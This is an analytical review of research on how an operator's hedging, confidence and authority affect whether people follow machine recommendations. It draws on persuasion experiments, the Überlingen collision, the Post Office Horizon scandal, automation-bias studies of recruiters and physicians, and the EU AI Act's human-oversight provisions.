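Experiments with witnesses and advisers mostly change the words or the numbers, but Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, kept the words the same and changed how they were spoken. They had 24 people read a positive review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once trying to persuade a listener to buy it. Each of 713 listeners heard one recording. On a seven-point scale, attitudes to the television averaged 5.17 after a persuasive reading and 5.01 after a normal one. In a second experiment, with 49 speakers and 1,104 listeners, the averages were 4.98 and 4.78.

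These effects are very small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. In another experiment the speakers wrote their own material, and some tried to persuade through their choice of words. This did not work, but trying to persuade with the voice was effective.

In the experiment that bears most directly on compliance, 1,313 people chose between guessing emotions from faces and guessing them from body posture, after hearing a recorded speaker recommend faces. When the speaker read the recommendation persuasively, 81% chose faces, compared with 76% when the speaker read it normally. The persuasive reading had a much larger effect on how confident the speaker seemed, about half a standard deviation, so listeners' impressions alone would have suggested a bigger change in behaviour.

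Even 5 points may be a little too high. Van Zant and Berger used only two speakers for this experiment, picked from 44 because their volume changed in the typical way while their pitch and speed stayed fairly steady. They acknowledge that these two speakers may have been unusually persuasive.

The persuasive speakers had mainly spoken more loudly and varied their volume more. The average increase among the 44 speakers was 1 decibel, close to the smallest change most people can hear. They also raised their pitch, but this had no detectable effect on listeners. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, found that lowering pitch at the end of a phrase signals confidence but helps persuasion only under some conditions.

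Pauses had no detectable effect on attitudes either, but this does not settle whether an operator's hesitation matters, because recordings in the sample of 44 contained only about one pause on average in either style. The study compared ordinary with emphatic reading, and nobody was asked to sound unsure.

People noticed that the emphatic speakers were trying to persuade them, but this did not make them resist. Listeners who had read that the manufacturer paid for the television review liked the television slightly less, but a persuasive voice swayed them about as much as it swayed everyone else. The evidence from these listeners is weak because the overall effect of voice was so small that the test could have failed to detect its disappearance among them. If the finding holds, telling hospital staff that the person demonstrating a new system works for the vendor would lower their opinion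 of the system but would not protect them from being swayed by the demonstrator's way of speaking.

The explanation Van Zant and Berger favour may not apply to machines that answer factual questions. A confident voice made listeners think the speaker liked the task more, which helped explain their choice. The voice also made the speaker seem more competent, but competence did not explain the choice once they had accounted for confidence. Someone choosing between two tasks has good reason to care how much another person enjoyed one of them. A dispatcher who wants to know whether a box is full does not care whether the operator likes the weighing machine. The operator's competence should matter more to her, and the effect of a confident voice could be larger or smaller than 5 points.

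Listeners who found the speaker pushy were less likely to choose the recommended task, but they were free to ignore the speaker. A forceful voice might work differently for a supervisor with the right to give orders, because it could make an instruction harder to mistake for a suggestion.

### The same words from a human and a robot

Hedging may also affect whether people like an operator. Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler (2013), in *How a robot should give advice*, compared human and robot helpers in videos. Some helpers gave direct advice, and others softened it with hedges such as "maybe" or with discourse markers, small words like "well" and "you know" that carry little meaning. Hedges and discourse markers each made both the human and the robot seem more likeable and less controlling. Using both brought no further improvement.

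The idea came from Torrey's observations of expert bakers helping less experienced volunteers make cupcakes, which IEEE Spectrum's *Polite Robot Overlords Will Be More Persuasive* describes. Kiesler concluded that "likable people equivocate when they are giving help". The bakers who said "Maybe you can try" presumably knew what to do and were being polite.

The article's headline goes beyond what the video experiment measured. Participants rated helpers on a screen, and none of them were baking a cake that bad advice could ruin, so the ratings cannot show whether hedged advice is more persuasive.

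People can be more willing to take advice from a helper they like, but a hedge also makes the advice easier to decline and may suggest that the helper is unsure. Suppose 80% of people follow direct advice from a helper they like and 60% follow it from one they do not. If half of them like a blunt helper, 70% follow the advice. If hedging raises the share who like the helper to three quarters and changes nothing else, 75% follow it. But if a fifth of that 75% take "maybe you can try" as permission to do something else, only 60% follow the advice, compared with 70% for the blunt helper, even though more people like the helper who hedges.

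Blunt advice could easily have the opposite effect, because somebody who resents being told what to do may reject advice that they would have taken from a more tactful person. The best way to speak probably also depends on what is at stake. When the advice is about cupcakes, being pleasant to work with may matter more than being obeyed, but an operator who needs a colleague to stop a machine before it injures somebody should put compliance ahead of being liked.

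Other experiments have recorded what people chose after hearing a robot. In *Rhetorical Robots*, Andrist, Spannan and Mutlu (2013) had participants plan a tour of a fictional city with suggestions from two robots. The researchers varied how much practical knowledge a description contained and how skilfully the robot phrased it. Both mattered, and participants included more of the landmarks that a robot described as an expert would than of those it described with simple facts. Changing the script of Karli and colleagues' cooking robot also altered what people did.

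Expert phrasing involves more than avoiding hedges, so the tour experiment does not show how much less persuasive an "um" or a "probably" would have made the robots. Choosing a landmark was also a matter of taste, with no wrong answer, and a better description may have made a place sound more worth visiting without making the robot seem more trustworthy.

### Language models that hedge

People using language models are usually reading and often want a correct answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine that ran on a language model. When its answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as the one in the title, people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Based on an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed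 the improvement to less reliance on wrong answers, although people still accepted some of them.

Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This does not establish that first-person wording works better, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can differ by very little. The experiment is also early, and people who have since spent years reading polite disclaimers from chatbots may have learned to skip them.

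Still, the result shows that hedged wording can improve people's decisions when there is a right answer. In nearly all the research on human speakers, by contrast, the hedge was a matter of style, unrelated to whether the speaker was right.

An operator who passes on a model's answer can undo this benefit. If a system writes, "I'm not sure, but this may be an infection," and the nurse tells the doctor, "It says infection," the doctor gets the recommendation without the warning. A nervous nurse might instead add hesitation to an answer the system gave without hedging. If the nurse says, "It says it's probably an infection," the doctor can't tell whether "probably" came from the system or the nurse. Under the accuracy account, the doctor should care which it was, because a hedge from the system reflects its assessment of the patient, while a hedge from the nurse may reflect something she has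 seen herself.

### The missing experiment

Only some of this research recorded a decision, and none of it gave listeners both a machine's recommendation and an operator's spoken opinion of it:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Conley and colleagues | Powerful or powerless testimony | Ratings of the witness |
| Price and Stone | An adviser's stated confidence | Preference between advisers |
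| Tenney and colleagues | A witness's confidence and errors | Judgements of credibility |
| Van Zant and Berger | Normal or persuasive voice | Attitudes, and in one experiment a choice of task |
| Torrey and colleagues | Hedges and discourse markers | Ratings of helpers on video |
| Andrist and colleagues | Expert phrasing by a robot | Landmarks chosen for a tour |
| Kim and colleagues | Expressions of uncertainty in written answers | Agreement with the answers, and accuracy |

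Sembroski and colleagues did set a human against a robot, but they varied the human's authority and not specifically the human's speech. A direct test would have to vary the operator's style, whether the operator agrees with the machine, and whether the machine is right. If each question has two possible answers, agreement and correctness produce four situations:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
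|---|---|---|
| Operator endorses the machine | Both are right | Both are wrong |
| Operator contradicts the machine | Only the machine is right | Only the operator is right |

In each situation, some listeners would hear a fluent operator, some an operator who says "um", and some an operator who says "I think" and "probably" without pausing. Testing the last two separately would show whether fillers affect listeners the same way hedges do. Besides these 12 conditions, two more would show listeners a right or wrong answer from the machine without an operator's comment, to test whether a hesitant endorsement is better or worse than none. The main outcome would be the share of listeners whose final answer matches the machine's.

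The researchers would need several operators, each of whom records every version. With only one actor per style, they could not separate the effect of the style from the effect of the actor. A separate group of listeners should rate how competent the operator seems, how much authority the operator seems to have, and whether the operator gave an order or a suggestion. Asking the main participants for these ratings beforehand might make them think more about the operator's manner than they otherwise would.

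An experiment has to account for whether the machine is right, because lower compliance can improve or worsen listeners' decisions. Suppose an operator endorses the machine's answer in 100 cases, the machine is right in 80, and a hesitant endorsement makes listeners 10 percentage points less likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. If the operator hesitates every time, listeners on average reject 8 more right answers and avoid 2 more wrong ones than if the operator never hesitated, so they make 6 fewer correct decisions. If the operator instead hesitates over 5 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, listeners on average reject 0.5 more right answers and avoid 1.5 more wrong ones, so they make one more correct decision.

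These two cases call for different experiments. To estimate the effect of hesitation, researchers should assign it at random, so that it is unrelated to who is right. They would need a second version, in which operators hesitate more when they are likely to be wrong, to find out whether listeners benefit from paying attention to hesitation.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that, when the operator contradicts the machine, 60% of listeners follow it if he sounds hesitant and 50% if he sounds confident. Suppose also that, when he endorses it, the figures are 80% and 85%. Confidence then lowers the share who follow the machine by 10 points when he contradicts it and raises it by 5 when he endorses it, a difference of 15 points. With one decision per person, an experiment would need about 270 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,100 in total, to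 have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing whether a difference this large depends on the machine being right would take about four times as many people.

The experiment would require far fewer people if each person judged many cases. With five cases of each of the four kinds, and a correlation of 0.2 between the answers of the same person, about 44 people would be enough to detect the 15-point difference, or somewhat more if people vary a lot in how they react to tone. But someone who hears the same operator 20 times could learn whether his confidence is a sign that he is right. To prevent this, the researchers would have to withhold the right answers until the end or use a new operator for every case. They might also study the effect of this learning by telling half of the listeners after each case who was right. If people treat operators as they treated the witnesses to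 the car accident, tone should lose its influence in that half once a confident operator has made a mistake.

Jules and McQuiston (2013), in *Speech style and occupational status affect assessments of eyewitness testimony*, showed 120 mock jurors a video of a man who had witnessed an attempted robbery, and varied his occupational status and how powerfully he spoke. A later experiment could vary an operator's rank and way of speaking in the same way, by filming the operator beside a machine as either a chief engineer or a trainee.

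An easier first step would be to adapt the experiment in which people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Researchers could replace one witness with a camera system that reports which car crossed the line, and have the other witness say the system is wrong, either firmly or with frequent "um"s. This would test only cases where the person and the machine disagree, but it would need little more than a new script and a few recordings.

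## Evidence from cockpits, hospitals and offices

People at work sometimes have to decide whether to follow a human or a machine, and they have far more at stake than volunteers in a laboratory. They are also trained, and they may be used to obeying the human. But each accident or scandal happens only once, so nobody can see what the same people would have done if the human had spoken differently.

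### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev's crew had followed an air traffic controller's order to descend, although their collision-avoidance system had instructed them to climb.

The system, TCAS, exchanges radio signals with other aircraft. It issues a traffic advisory to alert the crew that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate, so when one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

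BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the recorders of both aircraft:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
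| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says, "It says climb" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on a TCAS instruction |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again says that it says to climb |

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. An instructor, who was the company's chief pilot and in command of the flight, was supervising the pilot at the controls. The copilot sat behind them and had no duties on this flight. When the copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, the instructor answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller's second order cut the discussion short, and the instructor acknowledged it at once.

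The controller did not know about either TCAS instruction. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and was dealing with a delayed Airbus when the Boeing's crew reported their descent. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet because the Boeing's crew followed the machine and the Tupolev's crew followed the human controller. Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at about 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed some 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the two would have moved apart.

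TCAS therefore differs from the warehouse machine that weighs boxes. The dispatcher's decision does not change whether a box is missing an item, but TCAS's instruction to climb is good advice only if the other aircraft does not climb too. A crew that treats the instruction as one opinion among several makes it less reliable for both aircraft.

### Rules that supported both instructions

The instructor's documents were inconsistent about whether he should obey air traffic control or TCAS. According to the BFU, the Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. One table listed the response to "climb" under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". But the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but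 also required pilots to follow TCAS instructions.

The international rules were no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, warned against manoeuvring contrary to TCAS, but put the warning in an annex made up mostly of technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that this ambiguity had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the required procedures differently.

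In 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Pilots may not always do so. Squawk7777 (2013), a member of an online forum for pilots, posted a news summary of a Swiss investigation into a 2011 near-collision close to Bern, in which one crew reportedly followed TCAS at first and then went back to the controller's instructions. A copied news summary is weak evidence, but it illustrates what a crew might do if a rule conflicts with a habit of obeying controllers.

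The BFU offers three possible reasons for the instructor's choice. He may have expected the controller to be right, doubted that TCAS entitled him to depart from a controller's order, or not known that the other crew would receive the opposite instruction. The first and third reasons fit the accuracy account, and the second fits the entitlement account. The investigators could not determine which applied, or whether several did.

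Training may have mattered as well. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom and in a parked aircraft, but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, and they began to descend within about two seconds of its instruction. This comparison is weak evidence for simulator training, because the controller gave the Boeing's crew no conflicting order.

### Why the recording cannot isolate tone

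The BFU's report gives two accounts of how urgent the controller sounded that are hard to reconcile, which makes the case hard to use as evidence about the effect of an urgent voice. In its analysis of air traffic control, the BFU found that the wording of his first order did not match the urgency of the situation, and that he should have said "immediately" instead of "expedite". In its analysis of the Tupolev crew's decision, it found that he conveyed considerable urgency through his words and tone.

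The instructor told the pilot to descend before the controller had finished his first order, so the controller's second, more emphatic order cannot explain the original decision, but it may have prevented the crew from changing their minds. Three seconds after the copilot first said "It says climb", the pilot pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Two seconds after the controller began to repeat his order, the pilot pushed forward again.

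The investigators think the pilot pulled back to steady a descent that had begun abruptly, although it looks as if he wavered until he heard the controller again. They mention a delayed reaction to TCAS or to the copilot only as another possibility. They do say that the controller's second order confirmed the decision for both pilots.

The order of the instructions may also have affected the crew's response. The controller spoke seven seconds before TCAS instructed the crew to climb, by which time they were already starting to descend. People may stick with a course of action they have begun, whoever suggested it. To separate the effect of order from that of the controller's rank and manner, investigators would need similar crews who heard TCAS first.

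Accident reports also give a distorted picture of how often people side with a human. Suppose crews face 1,000 conflicts of this kind and follow the controller in 200 of them. If two of those 200 end in a collision and none of the other 800 do, crews will have followed the controller in 20% of all conflicts but in 100% of the ones that accident investigators study.

A flight simulator experiment could supply the missing comparison between hesitant and firm controllers. The BFU found that the Boeing crew's TCAS training, which was typical of the industry, did not include a conflict between TCAS and a controller. A training centre could add one and randomly assign crews to hear the same order in a hesitant or a firm voice. If 10% of crews would follow the hesitant controller and 30% the firm one, the experiment would need about 124 crews for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because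 pilots now learn that TCAS takes priority, the researchers should also record how long crews take to respond. TCAS is designed for pilots to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, so a firm voice could do harm just by delaying them.

### Softened speech by junior crew members

The Tupolev's copilot is in some ways a better example of an operator than the controller is. He was in the cockpit with the machine, passed on its instruction and seems to have thought the crew should follow it. The BFU concludes that he was not assertive enough to get the instructor to fully consider his view. The instructor outranked him and had made the decision without consulting anyone, which the investigators think may have discouraged the others from speaking up.

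The copilot's rank and manner both put him at a disadvantage, and we cannot tell from the recording which mattered more. He mentioned the instruction to climb within three seconds and again after it changed, though in hindsight it is easy to call him unassertive. His "Descend?" sounds tentative, but a firm "No, climb!" might also have failed coming from someone with no duties on the flight.

In *The quantitative study of communicative success*, Linde (1988) analysed cockpit transcripts from accidents and simulator sessions for "mitigation", the use of hints, questions and polite forms to soften what a speaker says. Junior crew members softened their speech more than their superiors did, and crews softened it less once they recognised an emergency. Captains were less likely to take up suggestions that junior crew members had softened.

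That last finding is close to what we would expect from the research on powerless speech, but there is another possible explanation. Junior pilots may hint when they have only a vague worry and speak plainly when they can see the problem. Captains would then have ignored hints more often than plain statements because the hints were weaker evidence, which fits the accuracy account.

Air Florida Flight 90 crashed in Washington on 13 January 1982. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines, so the gauges showed much more thrust than the engines were producing. During the take-off run, the first officer said that something didn't seem right. The captain replied that it was right. The first officer disagreed, then added, "Maybe it is." The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's report cited the captain's failure to abandon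 the take-off after the first officer drew his attention to the odd readings.

In this conflict case, a human hesitantly questioned a machine's output and was right. The first officer may have said "maybe" out of deference to the captain, but he may also have been unsure, since the gauges didn't match the feel of the aircraft. Either way, the captain made a mistake by ignoring him. Stopping on the runway would have taken only a few minutes, so even a small chance that the gauges were wrong was a good reason to stop. Listeners who treat a hedged warning as weak evidence still need to consider what will happen if it is true.

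A speaker can also be polite without softening a warning. Fischer and Orasanu studied how pilots challenge each other's errors and found that first officers tended to hint, while captains tended to give commands. Pilots of both ranks thought it more effective to state what the crew needed to do and why, as in "We need to turn soon, there's a storm ahead." These judgements were about imagined situations, so they show only what pilots think would work on them.

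### A second pilot is not a second opinion

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier and colleagues (2001) tested whether this protects against errors caused by relying on automation. They compared professional pilots flying a simulator alone with pilots in crews of two. The second pilot made no reliable difference, just as a co-pilot had not helped the students in Skitka's experiment.

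Two pilots who check the instruments independently should miss far fewer problems than one. If each pilot alone would miss 40% of the problems that the automation fails to announce, both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If a crew still misses about 40%, the pilots' checks are not independent. Both pilots may be relying on the same display, or each may assume that the other is watching the other instruments.

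The result is useful because the pilots were professionals. Students might have failed to help each other only because they had little practice working in a crew. But Mosier and colleagues varied whether a second pilot was present, not what that pilot said about the automation, so the result doesn't show how the second pilot's comments affect the crew. Crews in which one pilot endorsed a false alert and crews in which one questioned it could have cancelled each other out in the average.

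### The Post Office and Horizon

In the British Post Office scandal, the human operators supported the machine. They were the Post Office's helpline staff, auditors and managers, who spoke for the system with institutional authority. The system was Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, which the Post Office used for branch accounts. Subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran many of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the subpostmaster had to decide whether to believe the system or their own records.

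Faults in Horizon caused many of the shortfalls. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. The BBC reports that the public inquiry found that more than 13 falsely accused people may have taken their own lives.

The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of senior people at the Post Office had known of bugs in the early version of Horizon. He wrote that they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* quotes a broader finding that both senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system was capable of errors.

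Whether someone "knew" about a bug or only "should have known" can affect how their assurance sounds. Someone who knows about the bug may hesitate when denying it, or may have rehearsed the denial, while someone who has never heard of it can deny it fluently and sincerely. A subpostmaster on the telephone had little chance of telling either of them from someone who had checked the system and found it sound.

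If helpline staff vouched for Horizon in every case, their assurance gave no more evidence about a particular shortfall than the warehouse operator's reading of the screen. Callers still had reason to take the assurance seriously, because it came from the organisation that ran the system and might know more than the screen showed.

Many subpostmasters have said that the Post Office told them nobody else was having such problems. This would be more persuasive than a general assurance, because a software fault should affect other branches too. A subpostmaster who believed it would sensibly conclude that somebody in the branch had made a mistake or stolen the money. The Post Office could compare complaints from different branches, but each subpostmaster could see only their own branch.

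### Believing the system or fearing the Post Office

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who were held liable for small sums and others who went to prison. A subpostmaster facing these penalties might pay a shortfall, sign or plead guilty while still certain that the computer was wrong, so compliance alone is weak evidence of automation bias.

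Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, is an example. She has described following the helpline's instructions to correct a shortfall and watching it double. She had therefore seen for herself that something was wrong with Horizon's figures, although her later guilty plea to false accounting looks like acceptance of them. She entered that plea after the prosecution agreed to drop a charge of theft, which made prison less likely. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

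Jurors' verdicts are better evidence of belief, because the Post Office could not punish jurors for an acquittal. In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of theft after a Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence about Horizon for the prosecution. The Court of Appeal also overturned this conviction in 2021. The jurors presumably found the figures, the engineer or both convincing. But they had also heard other evidence, including Misra's admission that she had signed false accounts, so we cannot tell from the verdict how much the engineer's endorsement influenced them.

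Subpostmasters' fear of sanctions could have made the jury's error more likely. A subpostmaster who hid a shortfall to avoid a penalty created false accounts, and those accounts made the subpostmaster look dishonest to the jury. People who went along with the system against their own judgement therefore produced evidence that seemed to support it.

The inquiry's first volume was not meant to distinguish belief from fear across subpostmasters as a group, and it cannot be used to do so. Williams explains in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* that he released the volume early so that the compensation schemes could improve sooner. The volume documents harm, and people who suffered none had little reason to give evidence. To estimate how much staff assurances changed belief, researchers would have needed to ask subpostmasters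 confidentially, before and after a helpline call, how likely they thought it was that Horizon was wrong.

### Recruiters who trusted the human and followed the algorithm

Experiments on professionals can include comparison groups, which scandals lack. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested 694 people in France who screened job applications as part of their work. Each read an advertisement for a human resources manager and two CVs, one a much better match for the job. Some then saw a recommendation from the head of a recruitment agency, others saw one from a fictional company's algorithm, and a control group saw none. Roughly half of the recommendations favoured the weaker candidate.

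The recruiters rated both candidates on a 10-point scale. A positive gap means that they preferred the better candidate:

| Recommendation | Better candidate's average lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Right, from the human | 0.77 |
| Right, from the algorithm | 0.63 |
| Wrong, from the human | 0.32 |
| Wrong, from the algorithm | −0.20 |

Recruiters' scores differed detectably from the control group's only when they received the wrong advice from the algorithm. Of those recruiters, 55.4% ranked the weaker candidate first, compared with 40% of those who received the same wrong advice from the human.

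The 55.4% overstates the rate of automation bias, because 35.8% of recruiters who saw no recommendation also preferred the weaker candidate. The algorithm's advice accounts for the difference of about 20 percentage points. The human's wrong advice added only about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are cautious even about the larger effect, because recruiters may have reasoned that the algorithm had noticed something in the CVs that they had missed.

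Yet the recruiters said they trusted the human's recommendations more than the algorithm's, rating them about 0.4 of a point higher on a nine-point scale. The gap was similar when the recommendations were wrong. A company that surveyed its recruiters would conclude that it should worry more about bad advice from the agency than from the software.

Recruiters who had screened more applications were, if anything, more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice, although the estimate is so uncertain that there may be no relationship. This gives some reason to doubt that professionals will resist errors that students fall for, but the study included no students for a direct comparison.

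However, the human and the algorithm differed in how they presented their advice as well as in their labels. The human's advice came as excerpts from a telephone conversation, while the algorithm ranked candidates by how closely they matched the job description. A ranking may seem more precise than a remark on the telephone, even if both favour the same person. The format of the advice could therefore explain part of the result, and an agency head who quoted a matching score might have been as persuasive as the software.

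The experiment also gave each recruiter only one adviser. In an office, the agency head might say, "The software recommends her, and so do I," or "I'd ignore the software on this one." None of the five groups was in either situation.

### Doctors and the label on the advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021) avoided the problem of format in an experiment where 265 physicians interpreted chest X-rays with written advice. The group included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. Human experts wrote all of the advice, some of it deliberately wrong. The researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

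Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but the other physicians did not. In both groups, wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate, and the labeled source of the advice made no detectable difference to accuracy.

This differs from the recruiters' results, and the identical wording is one plausible reason. When only the label changed, doctors were about as vulnerable to a senior colleague's mistake as to a machine's. The tasks also differed, since an X-ray has a right answer that a specialist can often see, while recruiters may reasonably disagree about a candidate. In both experiments, professionals' opinions of an adviser poorly predicted whether its mistakes would mislead them.

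When a senior doctor checks an AI system's output before passing it on, the patient benefits if the doctor catches an error. If the doctor misses it, the finding gives no sign that colleagues would be more suspicious of the mistake because a human delivered it, and they might be less suspicious after hearing that two sources agree. Gaube and colleagues did not test this combination, since each piece of advice had a single stated source.

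Their physicians also had no relationship with the radiologist whose advice they read. A junior doctor who disagrees with a consultant on a ward may have to explain why in front of colleagues, and may need a reference from that consultant a few months later. Like a subpostmaster, the junior doctor could go along with the machine without believing it. A hospital could test for this on past cases. Junior doctors would record one diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer and another after hearing a consultant endorse that answer. Half would give the second diagnosis to the consultant, and half would give it anonymously. If the first group followed wrong advice more often, the hospital could use the difference to estimate how much of their agreement came from deference to rank.

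## What the findings imply for human oversight of AI

The EU's AI Act will soon require many organisations to put people in charge of overseeing their "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency patients by urgency. Article 14 covers human oversight.

### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to:

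- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds a duty for deployers, who must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

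None of these duties apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment from July 2026, postponed them. For systems that the Act lists by use, such as the software that ranks patients, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

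The amendment did not change Article 14, but it softened a separate duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### What the article leaves out

The five abilities all concern the overseer and the system. Article 14 has no requirement about how overseers should tell other people about a problem, or how those people should respond. The five abilities are enough when an overseer's decision takes effect by itself, as when one person presses a stop button. But a nurse who overrides the system's ranking of a patient still needs a doctor to come, and a doctor who disagrees can leave the patient waiting.

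The warning about automation bias also doesn't cover the people who listen to the overseer. Providers have to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but the doctor in this example isn't an overseer. The article also defines the bias as over-reliance on the system's output, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) interprets as overtrust. That definition may not cover a doctor who never looks at the screen and relies on a colleague's assurance that the ranking is fine.

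Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that deployers should share the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, because research lists workload, accountability and the social environment among its causes, and providers cannot control all of these. They also think a mere notice about the bias should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

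The same reasoning could apply to how people treat an overseer. If a hospital's doctors routinely ignore the nurse overseeing its AI system, the hospital has arguably not given her the "authority" that Article 26 requires. This is an inference from the text, and no court has had to consider it.

Even on the broad reading, it would be hard to prove that an overseer's manner caused a failure. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely shows that bias influenced it, and they expect courts to rely on experts who review the records. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a log that records the ranking and the time of an override won't include what the nurse said or how she said it. The Überlingen investigators knew what the copilot had said only because the cockpit had a voice recorder.

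The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list, is the part of Article 14 that comes closest to regulating what happens between people. At least two competent people must "separately" verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Suppose two checkers, Ana and Ben, would each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If Ben hears Ana's verdict and adopts it half the time, both will confirm 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%. The rule is therefore much better at preventing errors if "separately" means that Ben decides without hearing Ana's verdict.

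### A correct objection that colleagues ignore

Suppose the hospital's system ranks a patient with chest pain as able to wait. The overseeing nurse thinks this is wrong, and she is right. She tells the doctor, "Um, I'm not sure, but maybe she should be seen sooner?" The doctor glances at the ranking and sees somebody else first. Research supports parts of this story, but each part needs an inference to connect it to the ward:

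| Step | Nearest finding | Inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse hedges although she is right | Linde found that junior crew members softened their speech more than their superiors did | Hospital staff do the same |
| The doctor thinks less of her judgement | Powerless speech lowered a witness's rated competence by about 2 points on a scale from −5 to +5 | One "um" has some of the effect of a hesitation every four seconds |
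| The doctor gives her objection less weight | Hou and Jung's participants moved further towards advisers they rated as more expert | The rating caused the movement, and a spoken objection works like written advice |
| The doctor hears a suggestion, which is easy to decline | 49% of Milgram's participants went to the end when somebody explicitly told them to increase the shocks, and 12% when nobody did | The wording of the order caused the difference |
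| The doctor follows the machine | Sembroski and colleagues' participants left an ingroup robot on when a low-authority experimenter told them to switch it off | Hesitant speech works like low authority, and doctors treat software like a robot teammate |

The final step needs the biggest leap. The doctor may have no loyalty to the software at all, and may just be busy.

The doctor could also estimate the odds sensibly and still make the wrong choice. Suppose missing a heart attack does 100 times as much harm as the delay from looking at the patient. Looking is then worthwhile if the chance of a heart attack is above about 1%. If the nurse's hedged objection leaves the doctor 90% sure the machine is right, the doctor still has a very good reason to look. The nurse therefore only has to persuade the doctor that she might be right.

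### A wrong output that colleagues stop checking

Now suppose a senior doctor oversees the system. The system makes the same mistake, and the doctor, who has only read the screen, tells the team, "I've been through this one, she's fine to wait."

He would plausibly accept a wrong ranking. Clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, and wrong advice made physicians' readings of X-rays less accurate. The team's reasons for believing him also have some support. Hou and Jung's participants gave more weight to human experts than to a high-scoring fellow worker, and Price and Stone's students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. These two studies used written descriptions and stated probabilities, so it is an inference that a confident voice on a ward has the same effect.

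The team may then treat his agreement as a second opinion, even though he has only repeated the machine's. The odds calculation shows why this would be a mistake, but none of the experiments described so far tested whether people make it.

The claim that they would stop checking is also an inference. The students in Skitka's study and the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study made about as many errors with a partner as alone, but neither study tested the effect of a partner's assurance.

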